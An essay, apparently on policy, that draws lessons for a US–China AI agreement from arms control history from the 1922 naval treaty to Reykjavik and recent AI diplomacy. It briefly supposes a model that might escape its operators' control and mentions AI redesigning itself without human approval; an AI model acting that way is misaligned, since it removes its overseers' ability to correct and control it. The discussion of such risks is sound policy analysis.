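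Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough. It is weakest when a country would lose its lead by taking a precaution. Suppose tests showed that a new American model might escape its operators' control, and a reliable fix would take six months. Chinese developers might catch up in that time, and parallel measures would not assure Washington that those developers would stop when they reached the same danger. Bessent used this reasoning to reject a pause in September 2026, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

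## Agreements rivals reached during intense competition

Several times in the past century, rivals accepted limits while continuing to compete. American officials doubted those earlier rivals too. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that in January 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower and his advisers questioned whether Moscow would ever approve a true agreement on nuclear testing. Four years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial one.

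### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning fleets they could hardly afford. They measured naval power mainly in capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). Costlow, a former Pentagon official, argues that Japan and Britain feared the cost of a building race and also feared losing it, because American shipyards could outbuild theirs. President Warren Harding planned to talk "sweetly and patiently" first and to race if that failed. Japan's naval leaders wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, but they settled for 60 percent because they expected to fall further behind without a treaty. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's instructions to its negotiators and knew the lowest ratio it would accept, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*.

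The Washington Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of capital ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands, which made it harder for any of them to attack across the ocean.

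The treaty had no inspections, since spies could already count large warships in the shipyards. It did not limit the number of submarines, destroyers, or cruisers of up to 10,000 tons. Competition moved to cruisers, and Japan soon led the world in designing heavy ones. A treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller ships, but Japan resented its ratio and walked out of the next talks in January 1936, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. The limits had lasted about 14 years.

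Costlow thinks the treaty did harm in the end. Hopes for further limits discouraged Britain and the United States from building even the ships the treaty allowed, and their late rearmament gave Japan a reason to strike in 1941, before they caught up. But Costlow also argues that the treaty mostly confirmed cuts that politicians had already chosen. If so, much of the blame for the weak fleets belongs to those politicians.

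Rivals sometimes limit weapons they consider important, as they did with capital ships, the most prized weapons of their day. The United States gave up a naval race it would probably have won. It did not expect victory to bring lasting dominance, and Congress did not want to pay for the race.

### The hotline and the test ban, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, to reduce the risk that delay or misunderstanding would lead to war. The agreement limited no weapons and needed no inspectors, since each side could test the line by sending a message. Updated versions of the hotline have remained in use.

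The test ban was much harder to negotiate. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of them. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He was especially worried about China, while Moscow was worried about West Germany.

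Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to police a complete ban on nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and new American data soon suggested that this was much harder than the scientists had thought. Soviet experts rightly challenged the US Air Force's estimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes, which was too high. The Air Force's work was so secret that the error took years to correct, and in the meantime it strengthened the case for more inspections.

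Moscow's final offer of three inspections a year and Washington's demand for seven were political choices, but the American number began with a formula. The negotiator Arthur Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explained that Washington wanted one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Scientists could not settle whether that was the right ratio. Soviet scientists expected no more than 60 such tremors a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists expected more, so Washington set a maximum of 20. In autumn 1962 Dean cited better instruments and lowered the number to between eight and ten. By April 1963 the Western demand was seven, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

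The two sides also disagreed about what they had already offered. A Soviet minister said Dean had proposed three inspections, which Dean denied. Kennedy told Khrushchev that Dean had mentioned eight to ten, not three. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev had just dropped his blanket opposition to inspections in a letter of 19 December 1962.

Seven inspections would have been considerably more likely than three to expose a series of secret tests. Suppose that ten of 60 unidentified tremors in a year were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. Three inspections would have a 43 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 74 percent chance. If there were only one secret test, the chances would be 5 and 12 percent. Weapons designers usually needed a series of tests, but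 a single secret training run might produce a dangerous AI model, so a small quota of random inspections would protect an AI agreement less well than a test ban.

Khrushchev considered more than three inspections equivalent to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". The negotiators avoided this dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. This removed the need for inspections, and the final talks took only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Each country could use its own instruments to detect explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

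Supporters and opponents of a nuclear test ban both argued that their position would preserve American superiority. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised Eisenhower in 1958 that a ban would preserve the US lead in nearly every size of weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in 1963 that the country could stay superior only by testing in every environment. They accepted the partial ban once the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring.

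The three signatories of the Limited Test Ban Treaty stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign and together carried out 73 more atmospheric tests. Underground tests became routine, and some leaked radioactive gas across borders. American officials noticed Soviet "technical violations" of this kind, but neither superpower publicly criticized the other, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013).

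Fallout had also harmed the countries doing the testing. A government study tentatively linked the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 American deaths from cancer. The treaty ended that harm but left weapons designers a more expensive way to continue. An AI agreement could similarly ban an especially dangerous method, such as letting AI redesign itself without human approval, while allowing other development. But other countries can detect a forbidden nuclear test from its radioactive dust, and AI development releases no comparable evidence.

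### Ships, missiles and missile defences, 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed three agreements to address different dangers. Their warships and aircraft had been harassing each other at sea, which had caused several collisions. Each country was also building long-range missiles, based on land and in submarines, in response to the other's, and missile defences threatened to make that competition worse.

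| Agreement | What it restricted | How the two sides checked | What it left out | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks near the other navy's ships | Crews reported breaches, and naval officers discussed them every year | The size of the fleets and the movements of submerged submarines | Largely; incidents became rarer but did not stop |
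| SALT I interim agreement | New launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines | Satellites and other national intelligence | Bombers and the number of warheads on each missile | Yes, for its five-year term and beyond |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Missile defences, at first to two sites in each country | Satellites and other national intelligence | Defences against short-range missiles | For 30 years, with one major Soviet breach |

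The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked partly because neither the US nor the Soviet navy wanted to lose a ship by accident. Neither had to give up weapons to comply, and each could see when the other broke the rules.

SALT I depended on satellites to count missile silos and submarines. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what the satellites were counting. This made each country easier to observe without requiring it to admit inspectors. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites found in 1983, long before it was finished. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and dismantled the radar.

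A near-perfect missile shield might have been decisive, since it would have overcome nuclear deterrence. By 1972, however, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any affordable shield by adding missiles. The two governments agreed to limit missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that year, when neither was confident that it could build such a shield. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against North Korea and Iran, which were not parties to the treaty.

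### Biological weapons, 1972

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. They were slow and unpredictable, the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attack, and continued research might have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but allowed work on defences such as vaccines.

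The Biological Weapons Convention gave its members no right to inspect one another. They could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, Moscow secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

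The United States could tolerate this failure because it did not expect biological weapons to decide the Cold War, and its nuclear forces could deter their use. A government that considered frontier AI decisive could not risk missing a secret programme for 20 years. The convention also shows that a state can sign a ban while planning to break it, so a Chinese or American signature on an AI ban without verification would be weak evidence of restraint.

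### Intermediate-range missiles, 1987

In the 1980s both superpowers had missiles in or near Europe that could reach their targets within minutes. Leaders feared having to decide whether to retaliate before they knew if a warning was real. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads. A ban on only the nuclear ones would have required inspectors to identify what each missile carried.

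The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors checked the missiles at declared bases against the numbers each side had reported, watched the destruction, and kept a permanent post outside one factory in each country. The sensor described earlier helped them identify banned missiles.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft. It also did not bind China, and both Russian and American strategists later objected to this omission. The United States formally accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. Even so, the treaty had kept an entire class of missiles out of the two arsenals for more than two decades.

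### What made agreement possible

In most of these cases, each side could detect a breach with its own spies, satellites or instruments. The INF Treaty needed inspectors, but they were looking for large objects at known sites. Where nobody could check, as with biological weapons, one of the two main parties cheated. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement were easier because they reduced accidents without limiting anyone's arsenal.

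Rivals also agreed more readily when they did not think the weapon would decide the contest. This pattern is clearest for biological weapons and weaker for battleships and missile defences, which governments considered extremely important. Still, no government expected to gain lasting dominance from either of those two before a rival could respond. Under the decisive view of AI, a government would expect to gain such dominance from AI.

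Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a survey for the think tank CNAS, lists 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs. By a simple tally of their verdicts, 28 had at least some success, six failed outright, six were short-lived or later collapsed, one had mixed results and three have unknown outcomes. They consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to restrict it. For example, states have mostly given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, which are far deadlier.

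The survey also shows that formal verification is not always necessary. Even without inspections, states have mostly obeyed the 1899 ban on expanding bullets. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas. Fear of retaliation can replace inspections when everyone can see a breach, but not when the breach is a hidden training run.

Rules about how to use a weapon in war have an especially poor record. Early in the First World War, German submarine crews followed the traditional rule that a warship must warn a merchant ship and protect its crew before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shell, and Britain armed its merchant ships and told their crews to attack submarines. By 1917 Germany was sinking ships without warning. The United States had tried to restrain submarine warfare during the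 First World War, but it ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of the raid on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

This is a discouraging precedent for the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military AI, because a force that pauses for human approval could be as exposed as a submarine on the surface. Scharre and Lamberth find that simple prohibitions such as "no gas" last better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. By that standard, the nuclear pledge should last better than the vaguer Shenzhen wording. Careful wording can also fail. The 1899 ban on gas covered only projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 and claimed it had broken no rule.

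The CNAS survey also warns that armed forces could be reluctant to put any use of AI off limits if they see it as a "game-changing" technology, even where the claims made for it are exaggerated. This supports the case against race framing, though it is a forecast based on earlier weapons, not a finding about AI negotiations.

### Uncertain enemies

Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty about a rival's intentions explains when governments reach agreements. A government that is sure its rival would cheat has no reason to negotiate. A new leader or a domestic crisis in the rival country can make it less sure, because foreign policy might change. Its estimate of the chance of cheating might fall from 90 percent to about 50 percent. It still does not trust the rival, but an agreement with strict monitoring becomes worth the risk. A government that had expected cooperation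 may respond to the same uncertainty by turning an informal understanding into a written agreement with light monitoring.

Vaynman opens with the example of the INF Treaty. In September 1987, President Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The Soviets were studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in Congress. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped the two sides agree.

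The theory fits the 1987 agreement well, and perhaps the 1922 one, reached when Harding was a new president. It explains the 1963 agreement less well. Kennedy and Khrushchev had dealt with each other for more than two years, and the missile crisis had changed their view of the danger more than their knowledge of each other's politics. Vaynman accepts that states can also reach agreements in stable times.

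If the theory is right, race framing does the most harm when it makes officials certain that China would never keep a bargain. But believing there was a 50 percent chance that China would comply might still not be enough. In the worked game, a state that expected the winner to take everything needed 63 percent confidence in its rival before pausing, so monitoring would have to raise confidence to that level.

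### The famous cases are the successes

Historians and diplomats remember the treaties governments signed, but seldom the many weapons nobody tried to limit. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The count includes terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so voluntary agreements between equals are rarer still.

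Scharre and Lamberth's list also contains only cases in which someone attempted a restriction, so its 28 successes out of 44 do not mean that an AI agreement has a 64 percent chance of success. They say that states usually compete without any arms control. Diplomats also tend to choose problems they think they can solve, and several of the successes concern places or weapons that few armed forces wanted, such as bases on the moon.

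A treaty may have changed little even if its parties complied with it. Costlow extends this point from the naval cuts of 1922 to arms control in general, but it fits the test ban less well. The Soviet Union and the United States tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, then permanently stopped testing in the atmosphere.

Between 1958 and 1963 the same governments discussed both a complete nuclear test ban and a partial one. They agreed only on the partial ban, which, unlike the complete one, did not require inspectors. Because the rivals and the weapons were the same in both cases, this comparison is better evidence that verification matters than a contrast between unrelated treaties.

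### How far the comparison with AI goes

Unlike a missile launcher, which is large and takes time to build, a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. Its destruction is also harder to prove, because an inspector who watches an operator delete a model cannot know whether another copy exists. An inspector who watches a crew cut up a missile knows that it will not fly again.

Chips and data centres, like missile launchers, can be counted, which is why most proposals for verifiable limits concentrate on them. SALT I shows the weakness of this approach, because it limited launchers while both countries put more warheads on each missile. Under a cap on chips, better algorithms could similarly get more from each chip. The INF Treaty suggests a partial remedy. Its negotiators banned a whole class of missiles to avoid having to identify warheads, and an AI agreement could likewise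 restrict large clusters regardless of their use. That restriction would sacrifice far more, because large clusters have many civilian uses and intermediate-range missiles had none.

Daley also points out that some nuclear agreements depended partly on parity, with each side accepting that the other could destroy it, whereas a race that might end in a lasting AI monopoly offers no such basis for restraint. But the treaties of 1922 and 1963 show that agreements do not require equality. Japan accepted a smaller fleet because it expected to do worse in an open race, and Bethe's panel favoured a test ban partly because the United States was ahead.

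China makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so it might accept an unequal limit on compute for the same reason Japan accepted one on warships. The Japanese case is the best historical support for negotiating from strength. Yet Japan's navy came to see the ratio as a humiliation, and on the day Tokyo accepted it, one senior officer reportedly shouted that war with America had begun. An unequal limit also requires the leading country to stop short of victory. The United States under Harding was willing to do that with warships, but a government that expected superintelligence to settle the rivalry for good would find it much harder.

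A third difference is that governments owned the missiles and ran the nuclear tests, whereas private companies own most frontier AI. Companies would therefore have to do much of the monitoring, and Daley notes that each has its own secrets and incentives. Disputes over commercial confidentiality helped defeat later attempts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention.

Verification is possible even when private companies own the facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty barred the building of oversized warships within a signatory's jurisdiction, even for foreign customers. When a shipyard took an order for a foreign warship, its government had to tell the other signatories when the contract was signed and when construction began. A duty to declare large AI training runs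 would work in much the same way, although AI companies, unlike the builders of battleships, also sell their products to the public.

Other countries also complicate a US–China agreement. Arms control between the superpowers was easier because few states could build long-range missiles, and the ABM and INF treaties came under strain as more states gained that ability. Open-weight models likewise let other countries start only months behind the frontier. A limit agreed by the United States and China would therefore need the cooperation of the countries that make advanced chips or host large data centres.

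## Agreements that failed over hopes for a decisive weapon

Under the treaties described so far, no government gave up a weapon that it expected to settle the rivalry for good. Three other negotiations came closer to testing whether a government would do so. In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, around 1970 it led in missiles carrying several warheads, and in 1986 it hoped to build a shield against missiles.

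### The Baruch Plan, 1946

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy to a United Nations commission. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives the speech in full. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic plant, take charge of the world's uranium and thorium, and have the exclusive right to research atomic explosives. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the control system was working.

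Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. His draft convention would have banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy them within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021).

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | The authority surveys uranium and takes over dangerous plants | States ban atomic weapons and destroy them |
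| Later | The United States gives up its bombs and its remaining secrets | States agree on inspections |
| Who is exposed if the process stops halfway | The Soviet Union, which has opened its mines and plants to a rival that still has bombs | The United States, which has destroyed its bombs without being able to check for a Soviet programme |

The American sequence protected the leading country at every step. The United States could go on making bombs while the authority was being set up, and Baruch set no date for production to stop. If the arrangement had collapsed midway, the Soviet Union would have lost years of work and revealed where its uranium was. Gromyko's sequence moved most of the risk to the United States. But even after destroying its bombs, the United States would still have had scientists who knew how to build them, so neither sequence would have made the two countries equal.

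Baruch wanted controls first because he feared a breakout. He thought a country starting from scratch might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an international plant could do it in 12 months or less. He said a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up "winning weapons".

Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, draws on Stalin's cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American atomic monopoly. A Soviet scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where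 the Soviet Union had a veto. When the commission voted on 31 December, ten members supported Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented their adoption.

Mistrust explains much of this failure. *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, recounts that American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered changing the order of steps. They were rapidly demobilising their army and regarded the bomb as their protection against Soviet troops in Europe. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. If Gromyko was right, a fairer order of steps would not have saved the plan.

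The US and Soviet governments each thought the atomic bomb too important to leave to the other, but the United States did not expect its monopoly to last. Baruch estimated that it might end in several years. The case is therefore a better example of fear of a rival's advantage than of hope for lasting dominance.

The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for negotiating from strength, and a discouraging one, because the Soviet Union kept racing to build an atomic bomb even though the United States had a monopoly. Supporters of that strategy can reply that Stalin was an exceptionally difficult partner and that Baruch offered him little at the start. A US–China agreement that required Chinese data centres to open to inspectors before the United States accepted any limit would repeat the mistake of offering little at the start.

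The monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in 1949, and within about five years both countries had hydrogen bombs. This removed the dispute over who should disarm first but did not produce restraint. The physicist von Hippel (2017) recounts in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* that in 1961 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged Nikita Khrushchev to continue a pause in testing. Khrushchev answered that tests would show the United States that it could not intimidate the Soviet Union. The partial test ban came two years later, after the Cuban missile crisis.

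### Multiple warheads and SALT I, 1968–1975

MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) allow one missile to send warheads to several targets. The United States first tested them in flight in August 1968 and began deploying them in June 1970. The SALT talks with the Soviet Union had opened in November 1969, so the two countries had a short time to ban MIRVs before either had many. In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons.

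That spring each government made an offer that suited its own position. Washington proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with inspectors at missile sites. This would have kept the Soviet Union from developing a weapon the United States had already tested. Moscow proposed a ban on producing and deploying MIRVs, without inspectors, that still allowed testing so that it could catch up. SALT I, which the two sides signed in May 1972, limited missile launchers but not MIRVs.

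Verification was difficult because satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. A ban on flight tests would have been much easier to check, but delay made it the least fair version of the agreement, and it appealed less to Moscow once the Americans had done their testing.

Another reason the United States kept MIRVs was its fear of Soviet missile defences, which extra warheads could overwhelm. But it went on deploying MIRVs after the ABM Treaty limited those defences, which suggests that it also wanted to keep an advantage. Coe and Vaynman cite James Cameron, who argues that beliefs about nuclear superiority affected American willingness to negotiate, and John Maurer, who finds that Washington favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

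Coe and Vaynman object that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, so the desire alone cannot prevent a deal. SALT I partly supports them, because the United States accepted an agreement that capped the growing number of Soviet launchers but did not restrict its own technical lead. Belief in the value of that lead determined what the agreement left out, but did not prevent an agreement. Their objection fits the atomic bomb less well, because Moscow would not accept any arrangement that prolonged the American monopoly.

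MIRVs were never a decisive asset in the strict sense, since Soviet submarines could still retaliate. The American lead in testing also lasted only five years. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975, on larger missiles. MIRVs, which the United States had protected as an advantage, now threatened its own land-based missiles. The American Minuteman III carried three warheads, while the Soviet SS-18 could carry ten. A force of 308 SS-18s could therefore deliver 3,080 warheads, nearly three for each of the roughly 1,050 American missile silos.

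Henry Kissinger, who had directed American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of a world with MIRVs. By then a ban would have required both countries to dismantle weapons they had paid for. The United States and Russia agreed in 1993 to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles, but that treaty never took effect. The case is a warning against exempting an AI technique from an agreement because one country leads in it, especially if the lead is likely to last months rather than years.

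### Reykjavik, 1986

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence. He hoped to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Soviet planners saw the defences as potentially decisive, although nobody had built them, because they thought the United States might use them to stop the few Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike.

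Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), each brought a text to the last session that would keep both countries in the ABM Treaty for ten years. Both texts would also halve strategic weapons in the first five years. In the next five, the American text would eliminate the remaining ballistic missiles, while the Soviet text would eliminate all strategic weapons, including bombers. This difference mattered because the Soviet Union had a larger share of its warheads on land-based missiles. The two leaders soon set this difference aside, and each said he would be willing to eliminate all nuclear weapons.

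Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on where the United States might test missile defences during those ten years. Gorbachev wanted to confine the tests to laboratories. Reagan wanted to allow whatever testing the ABM Treaty permitted, and the two governments interpreted that treaty differently. Reagan said it was "a question of one word", and Gorbachev answered that it was a question of principle.

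Deep cuts made the shield more worrying. Suppose a defence stopped 90 percent of incoming warheads. If the Soviet Union could retaliate with 5,000, 500 would get through, but if it had only 100 left, just ten would. A defence too weak to matter against a large arsenal might therefore have mattered a great deal halfway through disarmament. Reagan replied that the United States would deploy nothing for ten years, and by then there would be no missiles to stop. He saw the shield as insurance against a future madman who rebuilt them, and offered to share it.

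Domestic politics also limited both leaders. Reagan said he had promised the American people not to give up SDI, and that right-wing critics were already "kicking his brains out". Gorbachev said if he accepted tests outside the laboratory, people at home would call him a dummy.

Trust was another problem. The National Security Archive (2006), which published both countries' records, quotes the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov telling the American negotiators that their proposal required "an exceptional level of trust". Even if the leaders had settled the dispute over laboratories, their agreement might have failed in Washington, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned after the summit that eliminating ballistic missiles would require large increases in spending on conventional forces.

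Reykjavik is nevertheless the strongest of the three cases for the view that hopes for a decisive weapon block agreement. The leaders agreed on nearly everything except Reagan's missile shield, and verification was not the final obstacle. But the fear that the shield would be decisive was mostly Soviet. Reagan did not present it as a route to dominance, but Gorbachev could not rely on his assurances about how a later president would use it. Beijing could likewise fear an American superintelligence even if Washington described it as purely defensive.

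### Why Moscow separated the issues

Less than five months after Reykjavik, Gorbachev stopped insisting that every nuclear agreement depend on limits to SDI, the position that had prevented a deal. On 26 February 1987 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, decided to negotiate separately on intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Gorbachev and Reagan signed the treaty banning those missiles on 8 December.

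One explanation is that Soviet scientists persuaded Gorbachev the shield would not work. Von Hippel, who helped organise a scientists' forum in Moscow that February, recalls that Sakharov argued there for separating the issues because SDI would never have much military value. Gorbachev later wrote that the forum had greatly impressed him and that he discussed it with the Politburo before the decision. Scientists advising him under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had also convinced him that Soviet countermeasures could defeat any shield for a tenth of what the Americans were spending.

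The dates make it hard to treat this as the main cause.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Soon after March 1983 | A Soviet commission under Velikhov begins assessing beam weapons and later concludes that prototypes are unlikely before about 2000 |
| July 1985 | The Soviet government approves large research programmes of its own on missile defence and space weapons |
| December 1985 | Velikhov publicly rejects matching SDI and promises countermeasures |
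| October 1986 | Gorbachev refuses a deal without laboratory limits |
| February 1987 | The Politburo separates the issues |
| July 1987 | Detailed plans for countermeasures reach the Soviet Defence Council |

The scientists had been sceptical well before Reykjavik, so growing doubt among them cannot explain why Gorbachev refused in October and gave way in February. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig uses the papers of a Soviet defence official to show that confidence in countermeasures grew, and argues that this helped Moscow to pursue arms reductions. But the Politburo did not order faster work on countermeasures until two days after Reykjavik, and the resulting plans were ready five months after it had separated the issues. The plans probably did more for the later talks on long-range weapons.

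Soviet experts also disagreed with one another. Official assessments were sceptical, but the defence industry used SDI to win support for its own projects, many of which it had started earlier. Negotiations later weakened the case for those projects. In February 1987 Soviet officials cancelled a test spacecraft's weapons-related experiments, which could have embarrassed them in the talks.

A better explanation is that Gorbachev learned the package would not get him what he wanted. American visitors, including Henry Kissinger, told Soviet officials that progress was impossible while the issues remained tied together, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). The day before the Politburo met, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate the issues, in a memorandum based mainly on an analysis of public opinion in Europe and the United States.

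Gorbachev also had reasons to want the missile treaty for its own sake. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the treaty to a change in Soviet military thinking that began before SDI. Studies in 1968 and 1972 had found that Soviet forces could not advance even 50 kilometres a day across a nuclear battlefield, although their plans assumed 150, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation. Gorbachev described the American Pershing II missiles in Europe as "a gun pressed to our temple". The treaty would make the Soviet Union safer by removing them, whatever happened to SDI, and would leave Soviet long-range missiles available to overwhelm a shield.

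American politics also reduced the danger. After Democrats gained control of both houses of Congress, Senator Sam Nunn warned Reagan that they would cut SDI's funding deeply if he reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to allow tests of a space-based defence. Congress gave Gorbachev some of the restraint on SDI that Reagan had refused him. Vaynman's theory that uncertainty helps rivals agree may also explain some of the timing.

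The scientists' scepticism was therefore probably necessary for Gorbachev's change of position but did not trigger it. If they had expected SDI to work, he would have found it much harder to leave it unrestricted. Once he no longer thought it could give the United States a decisive advantage, he could sign an agreement that did not depend on stopping it. The US and China could similarly reach an agreement on AI-assisted terrorism without limiting the strongest models, as long as neither government made the agreement conditional on such a limit.

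Moscow kept preparing for the shield, however. In the month the Politburo separated the issues, Soviet designers began work on Albatros, a missile whose gliding warhead could evade American defences. They tested the warhead in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004, presenting it as part of its response to new American plans for missile defence.

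## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed on smaller AI matters without addressing their larger competition, much as Gorbachev did with missiles in 1987.

### From California to Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI risk when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Two weeks earlier, both countries had signed the Bletchley declaration on AI safety, and in 2024 each co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on AI that the other had proposed. None of these steps required either country to change the AI systems it built.

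The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement, and they held no second round before Biden left office. The main result of those years was the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, which the two presidents made when they met in Peru that November.

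### Three summits in 2026

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit by an American president since 2017. The White House announced afterwards that he and Xi wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

Some news aggregators reported a signed AI pact in May and an earlier accord in February. Both reports are unconfirmed, and later events make them doubtful. In September, China's Commerce Ministry described a meeting in New York as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The summit that followed set up basic contacts, which a signed pact would probably have included already.

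The New York meeting took place on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names the participants as Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. All three handle trade, and AI was one item on an agenda that also included tariffs and investment.

Xi arrived at the White House four days later. Officials had prepared the main AI result in advance. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that they announced plans for an incident line before the presidents began their talks. On 25 September the White House said that the two countries had established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and would set up a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council published a matching statement the next day.

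ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and State Council texts, which differ in two details. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November", while the State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" and expected it "in November". The White House had said that Xi accepted Trump's new name for the technology, but the State Council's English text does not use that name.

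The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The story reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability depend less on the two presidents' friendship.

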